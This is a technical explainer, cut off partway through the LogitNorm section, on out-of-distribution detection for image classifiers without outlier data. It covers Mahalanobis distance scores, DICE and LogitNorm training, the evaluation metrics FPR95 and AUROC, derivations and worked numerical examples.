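# Out-of-distribution detection without outlier data: Mahalanobis distance, LogitNorm and DICE

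## What the detectors do and how they are judged

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained classifier comes from the same kind of data as the classifier's training set. Image classifiers need this check because they ordinarily have no output for "none of these". Their last step divides a total probability of one among a fixed list of labels, so some label always gets the highest probability. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The network assigned a probability of 0.99 to one of its ten classes when given a picture from SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and 1.0 when given a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples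 in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

A detector flags such inputs so that a person can review them or the system can withhold its prediction. Mahalanobis scores, DICE and LogitNorm are ways to build one without training on example outliers. Mahalanobis scores and DICE work on a network that is already trained, while LogitNorm changes the training loss and so requires retraining the classifier.

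### In and out of the distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. This makes almost any input OOD, since even a new camera or a foggy morning changes the distribution, so researchers who work on image classifiers usually narrow the definition to labels. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of some 40 detection methods, counts an image as OOD when its true label lies outside the classifier's label set. An apple is therefore OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include dogs but not apples. A blurry dog is still ID because the blur changes only how the image looks, which is called covariate shift.

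Researchers usually treat one whole dataset as ID and others as OOD. Because OOD is defined by label, they must then remove any OOD examples that belong to ID classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, because they overlapped with the CIFAR datasets.

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs clearly do not. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 (a hundred other classes from the same source of images) and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD. Their far-OOD sets contain digits, textures and scenery. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), has a more precise rule, under which near-OOD data differ from ID data only in what they show, while far-OOD data also differ obviously in appearance. The distinction is less clear for ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000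 very diverse classes. There, Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them rather than by meaning. So for ImageNet, near-OOD data are harder to detect partly because of how the groups were defined.

Several related fields study much the same problem under other names. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes open-set recognition as the closest. Researchers in that field typically split the classes of a single dataset into seen and unseen ones, whereas OOD researchers use a different dataset for the unseen examples. In anomaly detection, the training data may already contain some abnormal examples.

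### From features to logits to scores

Follow the house-number picture, x, through the network. All layers but the last turn it into a vector h(x) of m numbers, the features. In the experiments of Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, m is 342 for a CIFAR network and 2,048 for an ImageNet network. The last layer is linear:

$$f(x) = W^\top h(x) + b$$

Here W is a matrix with one column of m weights for each of the C classes, b is a vector of C constants, and the C results f(x) are the logits. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of the same features plus a constant. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

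$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Mahalanobis scores use the features h(x) from this calculation, LogitNorm acts on the logits f(x) during training, and DICE acts on the weights W.

Whatever its point of attack, a detector has to end in a single number per input, the score S(x), which is higher for inputs judged more in-distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest one, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is just the confidence in the predicted class. Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score, which combines all the logits:

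$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c\, p_c(x) \qquad\qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f_c(x)}$$

(Strictly, the energy itself has a minus sign in front and is lower for ID inputs. Liu and colleagues take its negative as the score so that higher again means more in-distribution.)

If a network with three classes gives the logits (4, 1, 0), their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 58.32. The MSP is 54.60 / 58.32, or about 0.94, and the energy score is the natural logarithm of 58.32, about 4.07. Lowering every logit by 3, to (1, −2, −3), shrinks all three exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the MSP. The MSP is still 0.94, but the energy score drops to 1.07 because it depends on the overall level of the logits. In general, the logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score, which for the original logits is 4 − 4.07 = −0.07.

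The overall level of the logits can be informative. The CIFAR-10 photograph and the house number had nearly identical confidences, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. They argue that minimizing it raises the energy score on ID data. This argument is incomplete, because cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the loss does not determine the overall level. Measurements support the energy score better than theory does.

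*TriScore* (2026) still uses the energy score as one of its three components. Some classes get larger logits on ID data regardless of the image, so the method subtracts the average ID logits before computing the energy.

Nearly every comparison includes two more baselines, ODIN and ReAct. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which divides the logits by a temperature (as high as 1,000) before the softmax and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the resulting MSP. This shift tends to raise the MSP more for ID images than for OOD ones. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) clips every feature at a ceiling, by default the 90th percentile of feature values on ID data, and then computes the energy score. It clips because OOD inputs tend to produce a few abnormally large features.

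### Thresholds, FPR95 and AUROC

The detector accepts an input as ID if its score reaches a threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. The threshold is usually set to accept 95% of ID inputs, which requires only held-out ID data and no OOD examples.

Accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because it depends on how common each kind of input is. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Most papers therefore report FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. ID counts as the positive class, which makes an accepted outlier a false positive. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. It doesn't require choosing a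 threshold, and random guessing gives 50%.

Here are two invented detectors, tested on the same 20 ID inputs and five OOD inputs.

| | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1, 2, 3, … 20 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 10.5 | 90% | 20% |
| Detector B | 1, 2, 3, … 20 | 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.7, 2.9 | 90% | 100% |

AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID input scores higher. Here there are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. With detector A, four of the OOD inputs score below all 20 ID inputs, which gives 80 correctly ordered pairs, and the outlier at 10.5 scores below ten ID inputs, which brings the total to 90. With detector B, each of the five OOD inputs scores below 18 ID inputs, which also gives 90, so both detectors have an AUROC of 0.90. For FPR95, the threshold is 2, which accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs. At that threshold, detector A accepts one of the five outliers,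 while detector B accepts all five because they score just above the lowest ID scores, where the threshold lies.

Real detectors show milder versions of this. On a CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues found that replacing the MSP with the energy score cut FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, averaged over six OOD datasets, while average AUROC rose only slightly, from 90.90% to 91.88%. With SVHN alone as the OOD data, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC worsened from 91.89% to 90.96%.

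FPR figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers can differ in which class they treat as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their "FPR@95" is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the invented detectors, which have only five outliers, catching 95% means catching all five. Detector A then needs a threshold above 10.5 and flags ten of its 20 ID inputs, or 50%, while detector B needs one just above 2.9 and flags two, or 10%, so their ranking reverses. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, because swapping the classes and changing the sign of the scores keeps every pair in the same order.

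An operator cannot tell from either figure how many alarms will be genuine. If 10,000 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs pass through a detector with an FPR95 of 20%, and its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, it flags 80 OOD inputs and 500 ID inputs.

### What "without outlier data" rules out

Outlier data, or auxiliary data, are example OOD inputs that a developer uses to train or tune a detector. Training on them can greatly improve detection. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network to give low energy scores to images from a large scraped collection, average FPR95 on the six test datasets fell from 33.01% to 3.32%. But someone has to supply the outliers, and nobody can list in advance every kind of input a deployed classifier will receive. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if the training outliers share classes with the test outliers, detection becomes ordinary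 supervised classification. They found it so hard to collect outliers without this overlap for ImageNet-1K that they left methods that use outlier data out of their comparison on that dataset.

Researchers commonly use "without outlier data" to mean that a detector was not trained in this way, even if outliers were used to choose its settings. Liang and colleagues trained on no outliers, but they set ODIN's temperature and pixel step using 1,000 images held out from each OOD test dataset. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) object in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that this is often impossible because the developer has no such samples beforehand. Sun and colleagues chose ReAct's ceiling using images of pure Gaussian noise, which anyone can generate. Zhang and colleagues allow tuning on real OOD images but require that their classes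 differ from those in the test. Two detectors described as using no outlier data may therefore have been tuned with quite different amounts of information about outliers.

### Post-hoc and training-time methods

A post-hoc method adds a detector to a trained network without changing how it was trained. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, note that practitioners mostly use post-hoc methods. The best classifiers are pretrained on very large datasets, some of them not public, and few users can repeat that pretraining.

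**Mahalanobis scores** are post-hoc. Lee and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a separate mean per class and one shared covariance matrix, and score a new input by the Mahalanobis distance from its features to the nearest class mean. This distance gives less weight to deviations along directions in which the training features vary widely.

**DICE** is also post-hoc. Sun and Li rank the last layer's weights by their average contribution to the logits on ID data, keep the largest contributors, set the rest to zero and compute the energy score from the resulting logits. The original layer still predicts the class, so classification accuracy does not change.

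**LogitNorm** rescales the logit vector to a fixed length inside the training loss, so the network cannot reduce its loss simply by making the logits larger (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022, *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*). In the paper's CIFAR-10 example, standard training gave a confidence of 1.0 to both an ID and an OOD image, while training with LogitNorm gave 0.66 to the ID image and 0.14 to the OOD image.

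LogitNorm requires retraining the network. Only the score applied afterwards, usually the MSP, is post-hoc, and applying that score to a network trained the ordinary way gives the plain MSP baseline. Retraining also complicates comparisons. Mahalanobis scores, DICE, ODIN, ReAct and the energy score can all run on the same network, so any difference between their results comes from the detector. LogitNorm produces a different network with its own classification accuracy, so a fair test has to report that accuracy alongside the detection results.

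## Computing a Mahalanobis score from a trained network

Fitting a Mahalanobis score takes one pass over the network's labelled training images. The plain score measures the distance to the nearest class mean. The full method of Lee and colleagues also shifts the input's pixels and adds up distances from several layers. Most later work omits both steps, so this section starts with the plain score.

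### The plain score

1. Run every training image through the network and record its features h(x). Turn off dropout and random cropping, as at test time.
2. Average the features of each class to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, and pool the results into one covariance matrix Σ.
4. Invert Σ.
5. For a test input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean, take the smallest and put a minus sign in front, so that higher means more in-distribution.

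With N_c training images in class c and N in total, the formulas are

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i) \qquad\qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top$$

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\; \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Suppose a network has only two features and two classes, with means (0, 0) and (6, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25). The training features then spread widely along the first axis, with a standard deviation of 2, and much less along the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie 2 units from the first mean in ordinary Euclidean distance. The Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation along each axis by the variance along that axis, which separates them:

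| Point | Squared distance to (0, 0) | Squared distance to (6, 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4/4 = 1 | 16/4 = 4 | −1 |
| (0, 2) | 4/0.25 = 16 | 36/4 + 4/0.25 = 25 | −16 |

If the features of a class are Gaussian, the squared distances of its members from their mean follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. With two features, 61% of the class lies farther out than (2, 0), but only about one member in 3,000 lies farther out than (0, 2). *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this distribution in the same kind of detector.

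The squared distance from a training image to its own class mean averages exactly m, the number of features, however the features are distributed, as long as Σ is invertible. A network with 512 features therefore gives ordinary inputs scores around −500. Comparing the training average with m is a useful check on an implementation. Held-out images usually lie a little farther away, because the means and covariance were fitted to the training images, so the threshold has to come from held-out data.

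Step 3 subtracts each class's own mean because the gaps between classes would otherwise count as variation within classes. In the example, if the classes are the same size, subtracting the overall mean (3, 0) would raise the variance along the first axis from 4 to 13. The point (3, 0), halfway between the classes, would then have a distance of zero instead of a squared distance of 2.25 to the nearest class mean.

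The reason for using one covariance matrix for all classes is less obvious, and a conference reviewer complained that Lee and colleagues' paper gave none. One practical reason is that ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for 2,048 features. Pooling the classes gives 1.28 million images for a single matrix. Müller and Hein point out that this matrix is an average of the separate class covariances, weighted by class size.

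### Inversion, speed and memory

Step 4 fails if Σ is singular, which happens when some combination of features never varies within a class, for example when one feature is always zero. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, found this often enough in hidden layers that they used the pseudo-inverse, a substitute that exists for every matrix. They also computed condition numbers, which measure how much inversion can magnify small errors, for four layers of a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10. The lowest was 3.1 × 10⁵ and the highest, for the last features, was 3.5 × 10²¹. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so a matrix with the highest condition number is singular for practical purposes.

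The distance is easier to follow in terms of the eigenvectors u_i and eigenvalues λ_i of Σ, the form that Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use in their analysis:

$$\big(h-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(h-\mu_c\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big(u_i^\top (h-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Each eigenvector is a direction in feature space, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the centred training features along that direction. A direction with zero variance would cause division by zero, which the pseudo-inverse avoids by leaving that direction out of the sum. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) instead adds εI to Σ, where ε is small and I is the identity matrix, which adds ε to every eigenvalue.

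These remedies can lead to opposite conclusions about the same input. Suppose the example had a third feature that was 0 for every training image, and a test input had the features (0, 0, 1). With the pseudo-inverse, its distance is 0, the best possible score. With ε = 0.01, its squared distance is 100. A detector should surely flag an input that activates a feature no training image activated, so the pseudo-inverse can discard useful evidence. But tiny eigenvalues may consist mostly of rounding error, and dividing by them can make the score mostly noise. Numerical libraries treat eigenvalues below some cutoff as zero when they compute a pseudo-inverse, so anyone who uses one has chosen a cutoff, perhaps without noticing.

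The same eigenvectors give a fast implementation, called whitening. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors and Λ the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and define

$$A = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \big(h-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(h-\mu_c\big) = \lVert A h - A\mu_c \rVert^2$$

Multiplying by A rescales the features so that the centred training data have variance 1 in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance is then the Euclidean distance between the rescaled points. In the example, A is diag(0.5, 2), which moves (2, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 2) to (0, 4). The squared distances of the new points from the origin are 1 and 16, as before.

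With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, evaluating the original formula for every class takes about 4.2 billion multiplications per image. Whitening the features once takes 4.2 million, and comparing the result with the 1,000 whitened means takes another 2 million. The matrix A (2,048² = 4,194,304 entries) and the means (2,048,000 entries) together occupy about 25 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. A separate covariance matrix for each class would bring the total to almost 17 gigabytes.

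Fitting is cheap as well. The features of all 1.28 million ImageNet training images would fill 10.5 gigabytes, but there is no need to store them. Running totals of h for each class and of hhᵀ over all images are enough, since

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h(x_i)h(x_i)^\top - \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\,\mu_c\mu_c^\top$$

This formula subtracts large numbers from each other, so the totals should be stored in 64-bit precision. Adding a new class doesn't require retraining. Lee and colleagues compute the class's mean and average its covariance into Σ.

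### The argument from the softmax

Nothing so far explains why the features of a class should look Gaussian. Lee and colleagues argue for it from the form of the softmax. Start with Gaussian classes that share Σ, and let π_c be the proportion of inputs that belong to class c. The logarithm of each class's density is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant that is the same for every class. Expanding the square gives

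$$\log p(h \mid c) = -\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \text{constant}$$

Bayes' rule turns these densities into class probabilities by multiplying each by π_c and dividing by the total. The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h does not depend on the class, so it cancels, which leaves

$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_c^\top h + b_c}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top h + b_j}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

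This is a softmax over linear logits, the same form as a network's last layer. The quadratic terms cancel only because the classes share a covariance. Statisticians call this model linear discriminant analysis. Lee and colleagues conclude that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too.

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance are sufficient for a linear boundary between classes, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) puts it, but other distributions can also produce one, so a linear boundary doesn't imply that the classes are Gaussian. For example, we can multiply every class density by the same positive function of the features, rescale each density so that it still integrates to one, and adjust the proportions π_c to match. The function cancels in Bayes' rule, as the quadratic term did, so every class probability stays the same. The network's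 last layer has the form of logistic regression. Penn State's *Connection between LDA and logistic regression* notes that logistic regression assumes nothing about how the features are distributed, whereas linear discriminant analysis assumes they follow a mixture of Gaussians.

In the two-feature example, the last-layer weights are w₁ = (0, 0) and w₂ = (1.5, 0), so the second feature plays no part in classification. Changing the covariance from diag(4, 0.25) to diag(4, 100) while keeping the means leaves the weights and biases unchanged, but reduces the squared distance of (0, 2) from the first mean from 16 to 0.04. The same softmax classifier is therefore compatible with one covariance that makes (0, 2) highly unusual and another that makes it ordinary. Any invertible covariance matrix Σ can reproduce any given last layer if the means are set to Σw_c and the class proportions are chosen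 to match the biases. Lee and colleagues use this construction in an appendix, with the covariance they estimated from data, to build Gaussian classes that have the network's decision boundaries.

They also offer experimental support, reporting that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean is about as accurate as using the softmax. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet (another type of convolutional network) reached 94.13% this way and 93.61% with its softmax. The gap was larger in other tests. Accuracy fell from 77.64% with the softmax to 74.01% with the nearest mean for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, and from 68.69% to 63.32% for an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet. Even equal accuracy would be little evidence about the density, because comparing distances to different means cancels hᵀΣ⁻¹h once more, so accuracy tests only the linear part of the model.

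For detection, the term that cancels is the valuable one. Leaving aside the proportions π_c, the score is

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = 2\max_c\big(w_c^\top h + b_c\big) - h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$$

which is twice the largest logit of the Gaussian model minus a quantity to which the softmax is blind. With equal class sizes, the softmax confidence in the example is 0.82 at (2, 0) and 0.99 at (0, 2). The MSP therefore ranks the odd point above the ordinary one, simply because (0, 2) is farther from the boundary between the classes. At (−20, 0) the confidence is 1 to within rounding error, although the squared distance is 100. *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality* (2022) analyses this behaviour in general: as the input to a softmax layer grows without bound in almost any direction, the probability of one class tends to 1.

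Kamoi and Kobayashi tested why the Mahalanobis score detects OOD data, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD data. The standard score had an AUROC of 93.92%. The AUROC was the same when they ignored the class labels and fitted a single Gaussian to all the training features. They then split the 512 directions in feature space by variance. Using class means, the nine directions with the highest variance, which account for about 70% of the total variance, gave an AUROC of 88.09%. The other 503 gave 94.05%, slightly more than all 512 together.

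Those 503 directions are nearly useless for classification. In the version without class labels, a linear classifier using only those directions had 20.5% accuracy, while one using only the top nine had 94.1%, the same as with all the features. So the score seems to work because OOD images vary more than training images in directions that the classifier hardly uses, like the second feature in the example. This has little to do with how sure the classifier is of its label, although the derivation from the softmax suggests that the score would depend on that.

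Removing the class means can make detection worse, though. Kamoi and Kobayashi compared the full multi-layer method with and without them on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, using OOD data unseen during tuning. Without the means, AUROC against LSUN, a set of scene photographs, dropped from 98.4% to 93.0%.

The score can also be justified without the softmax. If the classes are Gaussian and OOD features have a constant density over the region of interest, then the ratio of ID to OOD density is proportional to the ID density. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate than thresholding this ratio. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses this argument for the score. The argument is valid for a single class but only approximate for several, because the mixture density sums over all classes, while the score uses only the nearest. *Provable Guarantees for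 Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) shows that the resulting error in the log density is at most the logarithm of the number of classes. For 1,000 classes this is 6.9, which is small compared with squared distances in the hundreds or thousands. The assumptions are a bigger worry. Nothing makes the features of OOD images, such as house numbers, spread evenly through feature space, and Müller and Hein found that the features of many networks are far from Gaussian.

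### Shifting the pixels and adding layers

Lee and colleagues did not stop at the plain score. Their input pre-processing resembles ODIN's, except that it raises the Mahalanobis score instead of the softmax confidence. The procedure finds the class mean nearest to the input's features, computes how the squared distance to that mean responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel by a fixed small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance:

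$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x S_{\text{Maha}}(x)\big)$$

The shifted image then goes through the network again, and its new score replaces the original one. Lee and colleagues chose the step size ε, which is unrelated to the ε added to the covariance, from eleven values between 0 and 0.2. The shift moves both ID and OOD images towards the training data, so it can help only if it raises ID scores more. Lee and colleagues report that it does help but do not explain why, which one of their reviewers criticized.

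Their other addition extends the score to earlier layers. At each layer ℓ, the network produces a grid of values for every channel, and averaging over the grid gives one number per channel. For a 34-layer ResNet, Gomes and colleagues list the resulting vectors as having 64, 64, 128, 256 and 512 entries. Each layer gets its own class means and shared covariance, which yield its own score M_ℓ(x), and the detector adds the scores up with weights α_ℓ:

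$$S(x) = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, M_\ell(x)$$

Earlier layers respond more directly to textures and colours, which the last layer may no longer represent because they are irrelevant to the label. A logistic regression sets the weight of each layer's score, and in the main experiments it was trained on images labelled as ID or OOD.

The weights can be negative. When Gomes and colleagues fitted them to three blocks of a DenseNet, with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD data, they got 1.0, −3.6 and −0.13. A larger distance at the first block therefore moved the score in the opposite direction from a larger distance at the other two. With mixed signs like these, the weighted sum is a small trained classifier that takes distances as inputs, rather than a measure of how far an input lies from the training data.

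Both additions make scoring slower. The pixel shift needs a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient, then another forward pass. Lee and colleagues' algorithm computes a separate shift for each layer, so a detector that uses five layers needs up to five backward passes and six forward passes per image. The plain score needs only the forward pass that classification already requires.

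In either version, an input can have a small distance without resembling the training data. Lee and colleagues created images by adjusting pixels to minimize the distance to a chosen class mean. These images looked like random noise, but the ResNet assigned them to the chosen class. In their tests, the Mahalanobis detector still separated them from real CIFAR-10 photographs better than the MSP or ODIN did, and the pixel shift was particularly useful.

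### How much each addition contributes

Lee and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributes, using a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data. They report the share of OOD images detected when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. This share equals 100% minus FPR95.

| Detector | OOD detected | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.47% | 67.53% | 89.88% |
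| ODIN | 86.55% | 13.45% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 54.51% | 45.49% | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, pixel shift | 92.26% | 7.74% | 98.30% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.45% | 8.55% | 98.37% |
| Mahalanobis, both | 96.42% | 3.58% | 99.14% |

The plain score clearly beats the MSP, and neither has any settings to tune. But it misses almost half of the house numbers and detects 32 percentage points fewer than ODIN, although their AUROCs differ by less than three points. ODIN also uses a pixel shift, so the fairer comparison is with the Mahalanobis score that has a pixel shift but no extra layers, which detects 92.26% against ODIN's 86.55%. On this pair of datasets, the distance seems to be a better starting point than the softmax, but much of the full method's performance comes from the pixel shift and the extra layers. Either one alone raises detection by more than 36 points over the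 plain score, and using both adds only another four or five.

The paper's main results all use the full method, with the step size and layer weights tuned on images from the same OOD dataset as the test images. Lee and colleagues trained a DenseNet and a ResNet on each of three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and tested each network on three OOD datasets. The full method detected more OOD images than ODIN in all 18 combinations. Its lowest detection rate was 82.5%, for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, where ODIN detected 70.6%. The largest gains were also on CIFAR-100. With the same DenseNet and LSUN as the OOD data, ODIN detected 41.2% of OOD images and the full method detected 91.4%.

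Another reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper wondered whether such gains came from the Mahalanobis distance, the choice of features, the combination of layers or the logistic regression. The ablation partly resolves this, but only for one network and one pair of datasets. With several layers and the pixel shift, Kamoi and Kobayashi's version without class labels had an AUROC of 99.10% on the same pair, against 99.14% for the original, so the class means contributed almost nothing there either.

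We can learn little from these early results about what researchers now call the Mahalanobis score. Müller and Hein note that the field now uses only the features that enter the last layer. They also describe the method as free of hyperparameters, which is true only of the plain version. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines the score the same way, without the pixel shift or earlier layers. Newer variants build on that definition too: *MahaVar* (2026) starts from the last-layer distances to all the class means and also uses how much they vary from class to class. If a recent results table credits its "Mahalanobis" row to Lee and colleagues, the row is therefore probably for the version that caught 54.51% of the house numbers, not the one that caught 96.42%.

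## Training a classifier with LogitNorm

Retraining a classifier with LogitNorm makes its softmax confidence better at separating ID from OOD inputs. The detector is then usually the plain maximum softmax probability (MSP), so there is no covariance matrix to fit or store.

### Why confidence keeps growing

Wei and colleagues trace overconfidence to the length, or norm ‖f‖, of the logit vector. Any logit vector is its norm multiplied by a direction f̂ of length 1. The direction alone decides the predicted class, and the norm affects only the confidence, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number keeps their order.

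The logits (4, 1, 0) give an MSP of 0.94. Doubling them to (8, 2, 0) changes the exponentials to 2,981, 7.39 and 1, which raises the MSP to 0.997 without changing the predicted class. If that class is correct, the cross-entropy falls from 0.066 to 0.003, so the network can keep lowering its loss on an image it already classifies correctly just by making the logit vector longer. If the second class were correct instead, doubling would raise the loss from 3.07 to 6.00. But late in training a network makes few mistakes on its training images, so the overall effect is to make the logit vectors longer.

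*Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) had already stated that, with the weights and the direction of the features fixed, the loss on a correctly classified example always falls as the feature norm grows. Wei and colleagues trained WRN-40-2, a 40-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and found that the mean logit norm rose during training for both CIFAR-10 images and house numbers from SVHN. In the trained network, the mean was 12.80 for in-distribution images and 10.91 for out-of-distribution images.

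This explains why the network is overconfident, but an overconfident network could still be a good detector. Detection depends only on the order of the scores, so confidences of 0.9999 for every ID image and 0.999 for every OOD image would separate the two perfectly. The small gap between the two average norms, a ratio of only 1.17, is more worrying.

### The loss and a training step

LogitNorm divides the logits by their own norm and by a constant τ, the temperature, before applying cross-entropy. With y as the correct class, the loss is

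$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j/(\tau\lVert f\rVert)}}$$

The normalized logits always have length 1/τ. A training step differs from the usual one in two lines:

```
for images, labels in training_batches:
    logits = network(images)
    norms  = length_of_each_row(logits) + 1e-7
    loss   = cross_entropy(logits / (tau * norms), labels)
    compute the gradient of loss and update the weights
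```

The 1e-7 prevents division by zero.

Doubling the logits now achieves nothing, because their norm doubles too. That gives a short proof that the gradient is perpendicular to the logit vector. For any positive number s, the loss at sf equals the loss at f. Differentiating with respect to s at s = 1 gives

$$f^\top \nabla_f \mathcal{L} = 0$$

Written out in full, with p as the softmax probabilities of the normalized logits and e_y as the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient is

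$$\nabla_f \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\tau\lVert f\rVert}\big(I - \hat f \hat f^\top\big)(p - e_y)$$

Here p − e_y has the same form as the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, and the matrix in front of it removes the component along f. For the logits (4, 1, 0), with the first class correct, ordinary cross-entropy has the gradient (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017). Its dot product with the logits is −0.21, which is negative, so gradient descent lengthens the logit vector. LogitNorm with τ = 1 has the gradient (−0.0214, 0.0856, 0.0494), whose dot product with the logits is 0.

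The code must let the gradient pass through `norms`. Automatic differentiation libraries make it easy to treat the norms as constants by accident. The loss then has the same value, but the gradient regains its component along f, which pushes towards longer logit vectors on correctly classified images.

The factor 1/‖f‖ gives images with short logit vectors larger gradients. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) describes the same effect in face recognition networks that normalize their features, and notes that gradients could explode when the norm is very small, although few samples may have norms that small.

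The loss doesn't fix the norm of the raw logits. The gradient is perpendicular to each image's logits, but all images share the network's weights, so an update made for one image can lengthen or shorten the logits of another. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero at every step, tends to shorten them. Wei and colleagues leave to future work a proper theory of why OOD images end up with smaller norms than ID images. In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) suggest an explanation for their own variant, which normalizes the features instead of the logits. They suggest that large features signal patterns that belong to the training classes, and that an OOD image's feature vector stays short because the image lacks many of these patterns. This explanation is plausible for LogitNorm too, but it is still a hypothesis.

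### Why τ has to be small

Fixing the length of the logits also limits how confident the network can be during training. Wei and colleagues derive a lower bound on the loss from this. Each normalized logit lies between −1/τ and 1/τ, so the best imaginable case has the correct class at 1/τ and all others at −1/τ. The probability of the correct class is then

$$\frac{e^{1/\tau}}{e^{1/\tau} + (C-1)e^{-1/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1+(C-1)e^{-2/\tau}}$$

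and the loss, the negative logarithm of this probability, can never be lower than

$$\log\!\big(1+(C-1)e^{-2/\tau}\big)$$

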